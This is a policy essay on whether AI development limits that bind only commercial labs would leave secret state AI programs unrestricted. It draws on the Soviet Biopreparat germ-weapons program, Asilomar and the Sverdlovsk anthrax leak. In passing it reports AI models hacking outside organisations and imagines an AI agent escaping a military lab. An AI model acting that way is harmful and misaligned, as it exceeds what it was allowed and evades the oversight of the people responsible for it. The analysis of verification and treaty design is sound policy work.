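# Secret state AI programs and limits that bind only commercial labs

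## What would a limit on commercial AI labs leave out?

A restraint commitment is a promise, contract, law or treaty that limits how far or how fast anyone may develop advanced artificial intelligence. Its drafters have to decide who must obey it. Companies are the obvious candidates because they build the most capable models today. But the armed forces and intelligence agencies of the United States and China have their own uses for AI, and a limit that binds only companies (a commercial-only limit) does not restrict those bodies.

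Suppose the leading American and Chinese companies all stopped training stronger models, and everyone could see that they had. The Pentagon still couldn't tell from this what the Chinese defence ministry was doing with its own chips and engineers, and the ministry couldn't tell what the Pentagon was doing, because the companies' promise wouldn't cover either of them. Each government would have a reason to start a program, or speed one up, in case the other already had.

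Limiting AI development became a practical question in 2026. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after disclosing in July that their models had hacked outside organisations, then largely restarted it. It adds that both companies later endorsed an open letter from more than 1,300 AI company employees who wanted governments to slow the pace. By late September, Washington and Beijing had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on advanced AI and to set up a channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

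On 8 September, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and Washington's lead in those talks, had already dismissed a pause, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Under a limit that bound only commercial labs, a later official could make the same argument about the other country's ministries, even if every company in both countries had paused.

### What there is to limit

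Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that people also use the term for any model whose abilities pass some danger threshold, regardless of how it compares with other models. If "frontier" means the best so far, a pause that binds only companies also holds the frontier in place, and a state program that has been behind could pass it just by continuing its work.

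An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers produce a model in a training run, which repeatedly adjusts the weights against examples until the model's answers improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training, the stage that uses the most computing power, as weeks or months of work on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then refine the model for particular uses in post-training, which takes less computing power. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model and train it further.

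Compute is the processing power that all this consumes. Engineers count the total for a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic:

total operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

A training run on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), would use about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. A limit of 10^26 operations per run would forbid it. Half the chips running for half the time would use a quarter as many operations, just under the limit. The calculation is the same for a company and a government ministry, but whether the limit binds the ministry depends on how it is drafted.

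A threshold based on the size of a training run is crude in any case. Bengio and colleagues find that earlier gains came mostly from bigger initial runs, while recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when a model is used. An agency could therefore keep improving existing weights without starting a run large enough to cross the threshold.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping a commitment. Scher and Thiergart study how the US and Chinese governments could each confirm that the other was honouring a bilateral agreement on AI development. They assume an opponent ready to spend billions of dollars on cheating, and they want checks strong enough to make a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. But an inspector who finds an enormous training run in a military data centre has found a violation only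 if the government had agreed not to carry out such runs.

### Three ways out for the state

The simplest gap is that the limit exempts the state, so a state program breaks no promise, whether the government announces it or hides it. The text doesn't have to state this exemption if every duty falls on a company. Ahead of the September talks, American officials raised the idea of asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report that the Center for American Progress cites. That idea would not have capped training, but it would have given duties only to the laboratories, leaving out an intelligence agency that ran its own cyber models.

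Rules can also leave out state programs by accident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo said that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Starting with companies is sensible, since recent incidents came from them. But an AI agent's escape from a military laboratory would still go unreported unless the rules also covered the military.

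A covert breach is different because the state has accepted the limit for itself and runs a secret program anyway. Scher and Thiergart design their checks mainly for this danger. They say a government might do this because the developer keeps the benefits of a more capable model, while the catastrophic risks are spread over everybody. A government that thinks those risks are fairly small could decide that cheating is worthwhile, even if it would have preferred that no one raced.

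A company that has promised to stop could still do the work under a classified government contract. Whether this breaks its promise depends on the wording. A rule that no company may train above a certain size covers the contract, but a rule about models for public sale does not. A company could comply with even the stricter rule and still give its weights to the defence ministry, whose own staff would continue the training on the ministry's machines. In some cases, different developers already handle different stages of a model's development, as Bengio and colleagues observe, so such a transfer would need no new technique.

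Even if the strict rule applies, the government that should enforce it is now the customer, and the inspectors may lack the clearance to read the contract. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know particularly little about models that companies use only internally. To outsiders, a classified model would look like one of these.

### Bound or unbound, open or secret

Whether a program is secret is a separate question from whether it is illegal, and the history of arms control includes an example of every combination.

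| | Program open | Program secret |
|---|---|---|
| **State bound by the limit** | American and Russian nuclear forces under the New START treaty in the 2010s: each side declared its forces and the other sent inspectors | Biopreparat, the Soviet germ weapons organisation, while Moscow was party to the Biological Weapons Convention |
| **State not bound** | French nuclear tests in the atmosphere after 1963: France had stayed out of the treaty that banned them | The Manhattan Project, at a time when no treaty limited atomic weapons |

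A defence ministry that has accepted a limit on its AI programme might declare its data centre and let foreign inspectors count the chips, or it might declare one data centre and hide another. A ministry under no limit might announce its training run publicly, or it might keep the run secret, which could be alarming but would not break any promise.

Even a promise by the state helps only if it covers AI development. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That commitment covers only how AI is used, so either government could keep it while training the world's strongest model inside a military facility.

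How a government can legally respond to another state's secret AI program depends on whether the limit binds states or only companies. Suppose American intelligence finds a large secret training program run by the Chinese military. If Beijing had accepted a limit for itself, Washington could accuse it of a violation, and under the general law of treaties, a serious enough violation would entitle Washington to suspend its own obligations. If the limit covered only companies, the program would not violate it. Washington could lawfully start a program of its own or ask for a new agreement, but American companies would still be bound by the limit because nobody had broken it.

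Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews with staff to be effective ways of catching a violation, and neither method needs new technology. An engineer who exposes a covert breach has evidence of a broken promise, but if the limit exempts her program, she has only leaked a state secret. Few people would take that risk to report something permitted.

Exempting state programs also makes it harder to check whether companies are complying. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments could be confident no dangerous AI development was happening in secret if they could locate nearly all AI chips and show that those chips were being used for something else. Governments can't show this for military chips that inspectors aren't allowed to examine. If chips go missing from a company's register, the company or its government can always say they went to the armed forces, and outsiders can't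 tell whether that is true.

If only companies can build frontier models, a limit on commercial labs alone might still be largely effective, at least for a while. Scher and Thiergart consider a similar case. If strong controls on chip exports and very strong security around model weights preserved the American lead, Washington could control frontier development by regulating its own companies, and in the short term it would not need an agreement with other countries. This arrangement depends on rivals being unable to catch up. It also puts the US government in charge of the frontier with no limit on itself, which Beijing would have no reason to find reassuring.

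### Where Biopreparat belongs

Biopreparat, which developed germ weapons behind a civilian front, belongs in the "bound and secret" cell because the Soviet government had joined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The treaty, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. It binds states, so the Soviet government's promise covered its own army, ministries and laboratories, and Biopreparat's weapons work violated the treaty from the day it took effect.

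If the Biological Weapons Convention had applied only to businesses, it would have forbidden drug companies to make germ weapons and left out the Soviet army. Biopreparat, the Soviet germ weapons program, would have been exempt, as lawful as the Manhattan Project was in its day, and Moscow would have had much less need to disguise it as civilian work.

A limit on only commercial AI labs might encourage companies to disguise commercial work as military. Soviet planners had the opposite incentive, because the BWC permits peaceful work with germs and bans weapons work. Since a commercial-only limit would leave military work unrestricted, a company that wanted to keep training would have a reason to seek a defence contract and later use what it learned in its ordinary products. This is a guess about incentives, and the Soviet case doesn't test it.

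A limit that binds only commercial labs would not stop a state AI program, because it would not apply to one. One can also argue this from the Soviet precedent, since a treaty that bound the Soviet state failed to stop its program and a limit that leaves the state out is weaker still. The argument reaches the right conclusion, but the precedent is unnecessary because the limit's scope is enough to show it.

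It is harder to know whether a government exempt from the limit would run its own AI program, and whether it would do so in secret. Biopreparat, the Soviet germ weapons program of the 1970s and 1980s, offers little help. The Soviet leadership chose to hide it under a ban, when discovery would have exposed the country as a treaty violator. A government under no ban risks less if its program is discovered. That makes a program easier to start but also weakens one motive for hiding it, though ordinary military secrecy would remain. Whether this makes secret AI programs more or less likely depends on what each government can build and what it fears from the other, and the Soviet case cannot settle either point.

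Biopreparat bears much more directly on the proposal to close the gap by extending the limit to states. It is a discouraging precedent, because the Soviet government agreed to be bound by the BWC and cheated. But it is only one case, and the BWC provided no inspectors or similar checks for germ laboratories. Scher and Thiergart have in mind a promise backed by chip registers, site visits and cameras in data centres. How much the precedent counts against a scheme like theirs depends on how Biopreparat stayed hidden and whether inspectors of that kind would have found it.

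## How did the Soviet Union run Biopreparat while party to the Biological Weapons Convention?

The Soviet Union had a germ weapons program for more than forty years before any treaty banned such programs. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces it to a secret decree of 1928. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of such weapons in war but let states develop and store them. Moscow still hid its work. In 1938 Marshal Voroshilov, the defence commissar, announced that the country was ready to answer a gas or germ attack in kind. The Kremlin's civilian leaders thought he had made a bad mistake, because they wanted the world to believe that only capitalist states had these weapons.

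The decades before the 1972 treaty are the closest Soviet example of an exempt program, and they suggest that a government can have reasons for secrecy even without a ban. The treaty made discovery more damaging, and the Soviet government responded with a much more elaborate cover.

### Scientists in search of funds

Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked for Biopreparat, recalled that by the late 1960s the Soviet biological weapons program produced so little that the military command considered closing it. Most of the Defence Ministry's highest officials had come to believe that nuclear weapons were far superior. Soviet biology was also weak. The state had suppressed genetics until 1964 under the influence of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who doctored his data and won the backing of Stalin and then Khrushchev. In the early 1970s, most Soviet microbiologists still didn't understand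 molecular biology, the study of how genes and proteins work.

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted chemist and ambitious party member, wanted to change that. He became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in his mid-thirties, and in the early 1970s he was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. In 1970 or early 1971 he sent the party's Central Committee a memorandum arguing that national defence required germ weapons based on the new methods of altering genes. He reportedly modelled it on a physicist's appeal to Stalin for a nuclear weapons program. Milton Leitenberg, who wrote a history of the germ weapons program with Zilinskas, lists three other scientists behind the memorandum, including the biochemist Aleksandr Baev.

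Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Ovchinnikov had little personal interest in weapons and wanted political influence and money for the researchers he favoured. They recalled him saying that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas can't say whether the quotation is genuine. People who spent their careers on illegal weapons also have a motive to remember their work as a way of paying for good science. Still, their account fits what happened next, when the government made biotechnology a priority for civilian as well as military purposes.

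The evidence for the memorandum itself comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director who later defected. He never read it and learned of its contents from friends at the Academy. Russia keeps the official archives closed. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 book, describes interviews with about a dozen former weapons scientists and dozens of other people. But the two historians couldn't establish why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or against whom it would have used them.

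If Ovchinnikov's motive was funding, he resembles an AI company that seeks a defence contract because a limit on commercial labs has blocked its ordinary work. Soviet biologists lacked money rather than permission, but they too could use military work to fund research they already wanted to do.

### From the memorandum to an organisation

Ovchinnikov also needed the support of the armed forces. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, disliked military questions and left most of them to the Defence Ministry, where the General Staff decided what weapons it needed. The military's chief advocate of germ warfare was General Yefim Smirnov, who had worked on the subject since the 1930s and was now defending an unsuccessful program against sceptical colleagues. Ovchinnikov gave him a new argument, that genetic engineering could produce better weapons and the Americans were likely to use it for that purpose.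 Once Brezhnev made his approval known, lower officials would carry out the decision without questioning it.

In 1971 the Soviet leadership issued a top secret edict that gave military biotechnology high priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. According to FAS's *Main Administration of the Microbiological Industry*, the Council of Ministers (the Soviet cabinet) set up a council on molecular biology and genetics in 1972, which brought together the Defence Ministry, the arms industry, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. The General Staff created a new directorate, the 15th, to replace the one that had run the old program. In 1973 the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers jointly decreed Biopreparat's creation. The civilian agency in charge of the microbiological industry signed the order that set it up on 24 April 1974, and Biopreparat took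 control of two existing factories that June.

Historians give different founding dates because they are dating different documents. Chas Bartolome's *Biopreparat* (2022) uses 1971, the year of the edict, while FAS uses 1973, the year of the decree. April 1974 is the best date for Biopreparat as a working organisation, because it was formally established then and acquired its first factories soon afterwards. The decision to build it came about three years earlier, but the exact date is uncertain. Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971 in some passages and around 1972 in others.

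Meanwhile, Soviet diplomats were negotiating a ban. Britain had proposed a separate treaty on germ weapons in July 1969, and President Nixon ended the American offensive program that November. The Soviet Union at first opposed treating germ weapons separately from chemical ones, but changed its position in 1971, the same year as the secret edict. It signed the BWC in April 1972 and ratified it early in 1975, claiming to have no germ weapons. The treaty took effect that March, eleven months after Biopreparat was founded.

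Zilinskas writes that the Soviet Union was already violating the treaty's main provisions when it signed. Strictly, the treaty didn't bind anyone until March 1975, three years later. The Soviet government used that time to expand its program instead of shutting it down, as a government acting in good faith could have done.

Domestic politics may explain why the Soviet Union signed the treaty while starting a secret weapons program. Zilinskas suggests that the program helped Brezhnev at home, where some of his colleagues opposed better relations with the West. Brezhnev is said to have assured the Politburo in 1971 that large military programs would continue while the country took advantage of Western credit and technology. If that report is accurate, the treaty and the program were parts of one policy. But nobody has published a Politburo record in which the leaders discuss the two together,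 and different officials may have pursued them separately.

### Who was in charge

Biopreparat was only one part of the Soviet biological weapons program. It officially belonged to a civilian industry, and a foreigner who looked up its place in the government would have found no connection to the military.

| Body | Part in the program |
|---|---|
| Central Committee and Council of Ministers | Authorised the work in joint decrees of 1973, 1981 and 1985 |
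| Military-Industrial Commission | Oversaw the development and purchase of weapons across all the ministries |
| Defence Ministry, through the General Staff's 15th Directorate | Directed the program and ran its own military institutes |
| Main Administration of the Microbiological Industry | Biopreparat's civilian parent on paper |
| Biopreparat | Developed weapons against people and made genuine medical products |
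| Ministry of Agriculture | Developed weapons against crops and livestock |
| Ministry of Health | Ran disease-control institutes that did defensive work, and a smaller secret project |
| Academy of Sciences | Contributed research from four or five of its institutes |

FAS notes that the Defence Ministry funded Biopreparat and that a lieutenant general headed it. Smirnov directed the whole program through the 15th Directorate until he retired in 1985. FAS's *15th Main Directorate* lists the directorate's three main institutes as those in Sverdlovsk, Kirov and Zagorsk. These stayed under open military command, while Biopreparat grew up as a parallel civilian system.

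The Military-Industrial Commission, a body of the Council of Ministers, connected the two systems. It supervised weapons projects from the construction of a laboratory to the finished weapon. It had little to do with the original decision, because biotechnology was new to it, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that its later role was crucial to keeping the program alive. The program was spread over several ministries and needed a body that could make all of them deliver.

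Anthony Rimmington's history of Biopreparat (2021) gives it 30,000 to 40,000 employees and, by 1988, at least 40 facilities in 15 cities. FAS's *Biopreparat* also gives about forty sites, a dozen of them major complexes, and says roughly half the staff developed weapons while the rest worked on cures and antidotes. If both are right, roughly 15,000 to 20,000 people worked on the weapons side, though many of them would have been technicians and support staff who never learned what the work was for.

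These figures also leave out the Defence Ministry's own institutes, which were closed to outsiders but had no civilian cover. Zilinskas has pointed out that insiders' testimony covers only the ostensibly civilian part of the program, while the larger and more important military part remains largely unknown.

### How the cover worked

Biopreparat hid in a civilian industry that already existed. In 1957 the Soviet government began building a plant at Berdsk, in Siberia, that made civilian microbiological products and could switch to weapons in wartime. It ordered a second such plant, at Omutninsk, in 1958. Biopreparat took over both plants in June 1974. Soviet planners had designed them for a sudden war, long before the treaty existed, but the design also suited a weapons program that had to be concealed.

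By the 1980s Biopreparat was responsible for most of the Soviet Union's biotechnological production, including vaccines and antibiotics, according to FAS. Leitenberg estimates that civilian work made up only about 15 percent of an institute's activity and was done for the sake of appearances, while FAS says half the staff worked on cures and antidotes. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because Leitenberg is describing institutes that mainly did weapons research, while the FAS figure covers the whole network and may include defensive medical work. Since the civilian work was real, proof that an institute did it could not rule out weapons research there.

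For anyone who wanted to know more, the security services had prepared what intelligence officers call a legend, meaning a cover story with supporting detail. There were two, one inside the other:

1. **The open legend** was that the institute did civilian research. This was the story for local residents and other outsiders, and the institute's real civilian work supported it.
2. **The closed legend** was that the institute secretly worked on defence against germ weapons. It was meant for employees who could see for themselves that an ordinary drug laboratory didn't need so many guards or such dangerous diseases.
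3. **The offensive purpose** was known officially only to people with a special "F" clearance. Zilinskas compares this to the American system for the most sensitive intelligence, and says that the germ weapons program had a higher classification than even the nuclear one, because it was about to become illegal.

At Vector, a large virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of the 4,200 employees had this clearance, by Leitenberg's count.

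The closed legend told employees that their institute was secretly protecting the country from germ attack. They had good reason to believe it, because the BWC permits defensive research and the Soviet Union had done a great deal of it. In 1960 Soviet vets gave 140 million animals an anthrax vaccine that military scientists had developed, and the number of livestock killed by the disease had fallen from 30,500 in 1947 to 3,500. An employee who talked would give away a military secret, but he wouldn't be accusing his government of breaking a treaty.

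More people at Vector knew the purpose of the work than the thirty who were officially told. Domaradskij remarked that you would have to be a babe in arms not to understand it. The other 4,170 lacked official confirmation and documents. Two departments of the KGB, the Soviet security service, sat in each institute and controlled its records and communications. An employee who guessed correctly might still have only his own opinion to offer a foreign government.

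Many scientists also knew little about the treaty. Those in the Defence Ministry's institutes heard about it and were assured that the Americans were breaking it. Biopreparat's scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about it. The party newspaper, *Pravda*, reported that the treaty had come into force but didn't print the articles that banned the weapons and required their destruction. Some of these scientists may be making excuses. But their claim matters for schemes that depend on whistleblowers, as Scher and Thiergart's checks on AI development partly do, because employees can't report a breach of terms they don't know.

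The program's leaders also had international reputations. Ovchinnikov joined the American Philosophical Society in 1977 and was president of the Federation of European Biochemical Societies from 1984 to 1986. In October 1986 a delegation from the US National Academy of Sciences travelled to Moscow to discuss the control of biological weapons. According to *Meeting of the Delegations of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences* (1986), the talks took place at the Shemyakin Institute of Bioorganic Chemistry, which Ovchinnikov directed. A later director told an interviewer that the institute had been one of five in the Soviet Academy assigned to carry out the secret decrees behind the program.

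Western governments had suspicions, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979. But they had no detailed account from inside Biopreparat until Pasechnik defected in October 1989, more than fourteen years after the treaty took effect.

### Why the treaty didn't get in the way

The 1969 British draft of the convention would have banned research aimed at producing germ weapons and set up a procedure for investigating complaints. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text.

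Article I of the BWC forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep disease agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also forbids weapons and equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes, but it doesn't mention research. Members didn't have to list their laboratories, and nobody had the right to inspect them. A government that suspected another could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

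Accepting a treaty that others might break made some sense to Washington at the time, though it looks careless now. Such a treaty still seemed better than none. The United States had already given up its own germ weapons, partly because officials thought them of little military use, so being cheated didn't seem very dangerous. Meanwhile, Smirnov and Ovchinnikov were telling the Soviet General Staff that genetic engineering could make germ weapons much more useful.

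The wording of Article I also made cheating hard to recognise, because whether work is banned depends on its purpose. Much of the equipment and staff training in a vaccine plant would serve equally well in a weapons plant, and scientists testing a vaccine need the pathogen it protects against. Offensive and defensive work had gone on side by side in the Soviet Union since before the Second World War, often in the same institutes. An inspector could have seen every room in such an institute without learning whether the work was meant for defence or attack.

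A short inspection might well have failed to expose Biopreparat. The hosts could have started with the open legend and, under pressure, confided the closed one, which would have sounded like an embarrassing admission. Repeated visits would have been harder to handle. Inspectors could have compared a factory's capacity with its sales, asked why a general ran a drug company, and interviewed staff away from their KGB minders. I expect repeated visits would have made the program smaller or slower, though no one can show that they would have stopped it.

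Governments still disagree about how to verify compliance with the BWC. From 1995 to 2001, members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and site visits. The United States rejected it, arguing that it wouldn't catch determined cheats and would put defensive and commercial secrets at risk, and the treaty continued without a verification system.

A cap on AI training runs could avoid part of the problem, because inspectors wouldn't have to determine a run's purpose. A run of more than 10^26 operations would break a cap set at that level whether it was for medical research or cyberwarfare. A limit that applied only to commercial runs would lose this advantage, because whether a run broke the rule would again depend on whom it was for.

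### The civilian pause and the Soviet guests at Asilomar

While Moscow was setting up Biopreparat, biologists in the West were trying to limit their own research. They had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA, and some worried about what they might create by accident. In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments until they had discussed the risks. *Asilomar Conference* places the letter in a series that began in 1973 and describes it as an unprecedented call for self-restraint.

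The pause applied only to "some" recombinant DNA research, as the researcher Katja Grace puts it in a case study, though people often remember it as broader. Berg's group asked scientists to postpone two kinds of experiment: those that might give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and those that inserted DNA from animal viruses. The group urged caution about a third kind and asked for no limits on the rest of the field.

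The letter had no legal force either. A scientist who ignored it risked the disapproval of colleagues, and perhaps trouble with journals and funders. These pressures work well on people who publish under their own names, but they have little effect on someone in a closed institute whose employer already forbids him to publish.

The pause lasted until a meeting at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in February 1975. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) counts some 150 participants, mostly American scientists, along with company and government representatives and 16 journalists. The participants agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume. The US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of such research, then made rules of this kind a condition of its grants, which made them binding, but only on laboratories that took its money.

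The organisers of the Asilomar meeting deliberately kept weapons off the agenda. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), which summarises Cobb's essay, explains that they feared an alarmist reaction and argued that the BWC already covered weapons. A statement accompanying the final declaration mentioned biological warfare only weakly. The historian Susan Wright is harsher in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, arguing that the meeting was meant to support voluntary safety controls that the National Institutes of Health had already chosen, so the organisers had to leave out military, industrial and medical uses.

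Some participants came to regret leaving out biological warfare. Jacobsen (2026), in *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War*, quotes Berg's later admission that they hadn't discussed it. David Baltimore, another organiser, said they had believed, "somewhat naively, that there was a treaty that everyone held to." The treaty was not yet in force when they met in February 1975.

A Soviet delegation attended the conference. A photograph at the National Library of Medicine shows its head, Baev, talking to another researcher there, and the caption gives his name as "A.A. Bayov". Leitenberg lists Baev among the scientists behind the 1971 memorandum. The South Seattle Emerald writes that three Soviet scientists at the meeting hid their links to the weapons effort and pretended to know less than they did, which fit Western assumptions about Soviet biology. They probably didn't have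 to pretend much, because by Zilinskas's account Soviet biology was far behind, and Baev had helped set up the country's first laboratory for the molecular biology of microorganisms only in 1972.

The secret program's civilian parent had created Biopreparat three months before Berg's letter appeared and had just given it two factories. Soviet officials did not suspend that work in response to American biologists' concerns. One of the program's aims was to produce disease agents that antibiotics couldn't treat, which is close to the first kind of experiment on Berg's list. But none of these accounts shows that Soviet weapons scientists carried out a forbidden experiment during the pause, between July 1974 and February 1975. They may not have been able to, because the pause lasted seven months and the new institutes took years to build and staff.

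Asilomar shows how a limit on civilian research can depend on assumptions about governments. Berg and his colleagues had no power over armies, so they left military work to a treaty. The treaty had no inspectors, and one Asilomar attendee had helped persuade his government to do the work it banned. Asilomar isn't evidence that a civilian pause let a secret state program overtake civilian scientists, because the Soviet program began well behind and Western scientists resumed work too soon to test that idea.

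Jacobsen thinks the scientists should have discussed weapons. They probably couldn't have talked the Soviet Union out of a decision it had made four years earlier, and Baev would presumably have denied everything. But an open discussion might still have helped by making Western biologists warier of their Soviet colleagues in the years that followed.

A limit on AI that bound only commercial labs would start from a weaker position than the Asilomar organisers did. When they left weapons out of their discussions, they could cite a treaty that the American and Soviet governments had signed, which a company that paused today could not do.

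### An extreme case

Biopreparat is the best-known secret germ weapons program because it was so unlike the others. About twenty-three states had, or are suspected of having had, such programs in the century after the First World War, and most of the programs were small and crude. Rhodesia's technical staff in the 1970s seems to have been one scientist and perhaps a technician.

Many biological weapons programs were also short. Chas Bartolome, drawing on Leitenberg and Zilinskas, says the Soviet program lasted 65 years, from about 1928 to 1992. The American program lasted 27 years, the British and Canadian programs 21, the Iraqi program about 16 and the Japanese program 13. The American, British and Canadian governments gave up their programs before the BWC existed.

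The treaty didn't immediately reduce the number of active programs, which probably peaked at around eight in 1990, fifteen years after the ban took effect. That count includes suspected programs, so some of the eight may never have developed far. South Africa, which joined the treaty in 1975, ran a small secret program in the 1980s and early 1990s. Iraq signed in 1972 but didn't ratify until 1991, so it was not a full member while its program was running. More than 180 states have now joined, and there is no sign that the great majority ever tried to make germ weapons.

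Any such count misses undiscovered programs, and small ones are the easiest to miss. Even so, most governments that promised not to make these weapons appear to have kept their word, including many that could easily have broken it. Someone who knew only about Biopreparat would expect far more cheating than there has been.

This may be less reassuring about AI, because many of the countries in the count had little money or expertise in biology, and frontier AI has no equivalent of a project run by one scientist. The United States and China can both afford something on Biopreparat's scale, so they are better compared with the few rich or powerful states that once had large biological weapons programs. The United States and Britain ended theirs before the treaty required it, while the Soviet Union signed the treaty and expanded its program.

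## What did Moscow and Washington believe about each other's germ weapons work?

Western governments correctly suspected for years that the Soviet Union was breaking the BWC. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was breaking it too, which was false. Without inspections, each government had to rely on rumours, photographs and spies.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in the book that FAS summarises, describe American intelligence on Soviet germ weapons in the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value." Few officials were asking for anything better. Christopher Davis, who spent ten years on the British Defence Intelligence Staff with special responsibility for germ weapons, blames "nuclear blindness". *The Elephant in the Room* (Davis 2014) describes a Western assumption that nuclear weapons were the only serious threat and that owning them was enough to deal with any other.

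### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak began in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. It killed at least 68 people. The first report abroad appeared that October in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with links to Soviet émigrés, according to Wampler and Blanton's *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (2001), a collection of declassified American documents. That month the CIA had an émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths. It considered a weapons accident possible but thought the evidence too weak to accuse the Soviet Union of keeping an illegal stock of germ weapons.

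Early in 1980, new reports placed the accident at a military installation. American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19. They also noted that the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, had visited the city. The analysts looked closely at the images only after hearing rumours from émigrés, when the images were nearly a year old.

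In March 1980, an interagency committee argued that the Sverdlovsk accident had released more anthrax than any peaceful purpose would require. Its paper, now published as the State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, gave a "high probability" that the site still had an active germ weapons program. The State Department dissented, agreeing that the accident pointed to a weapons stock but seeing too little evidence that the site was currently producing weapons.

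Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because anthrax was common in the region's livestock and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, according to slides Leitenberg prepared at the University of Maryland. The Soviet Foreign Ministry replied that the Americans were damaging the treaty by raising the matter.

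The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-standing opponent of germ weapons, to examine its evidence. Meselson doubted the agency's sources, which were mostly second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Other scientists pointed out that even if anthrax had leaked from a laboratory, it could have come from defensive research, which the BWC allowed.

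Washington weakened its own case by claiming too much. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) combined the Sverdlovsk charge with an accusation that the Soviet Union had supplied toxins, so-called yellow rain, for use in Southeast Asia. Investigators, including Meselson, found the yellow rain charge unsubstantiated. The agency was also unreliable on details. It thought a pressurised system had probably exploded, but people from the Soviet program later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter. The agency was right about where the anthrax came from, but anyone who had checked the yellow rain charge had good reason not to trust its claims without other evidence.

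In April 1988 Soviet scientists came to the United States to present their explanation of the 1979 anthrax outbreak, which was that the victims had eaten contaminated meat. They explained the large number of male victims partly by saying that the head of a household always got the biggest portion. *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (Einsel 1988), an internal intelligence memorandum, mentions a public meeting at the National Academy of Sciences and others planned at Johns Hopkins and Harvard. Meselson, who had arranged the visit, called the meat explanation "completely plausible," and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. The CIA's analysts didn't believe it.

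Meselson changed his mind after the Soviet Union collapsed and he could visit Sverdlovsk. He took a team there in 1992 and 1993 and saw autopsy slides that showed the victims had inhaled the anthrax. The team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military site. Livestock had died farther along the same line, and the wind had blown that way shortly before the outbreak.

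That established the leak, but the purpose of the work behind it was still disputed. Meselson's group estimated that between a few milligrams and a gram of spores had escaped, an amount a defensive laboratory could plausibly have held. American weapons veterans laughed at the figure and thought it must have been pounds. The treaty allowed states only the quantities that peaceful work could justify, so the size of the release mattered to whether the Soviet Union had broken it.

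The accident didn't end Soviet anthrax production either. Boris Yeltsin, then the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region, said he had complained to the head of the KGB, who told Ustinov to scrap the production facilities. Yeltsin later learned that the military had moved the work elsewhere. The new plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. American officials didn't learn its full extent until they visited in 1995.

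### What the defectors added

Vladimir Pasechnik directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, in Leningrad, until he defected to Britain in October 1989. Western analysts had concentrated on military sites such as Compound 19, but Pasechnik told them about a large civilian network that was developing genetically engineered germs. Because he had directed some of the work, he could explain its purpose, which satellite photographs could not show.

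His account still wasn't public proof. The British and American governments kept it secret, and President George H. W. Bush didn't raise it when he met Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta that December (Hoffman, 2010, *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*).

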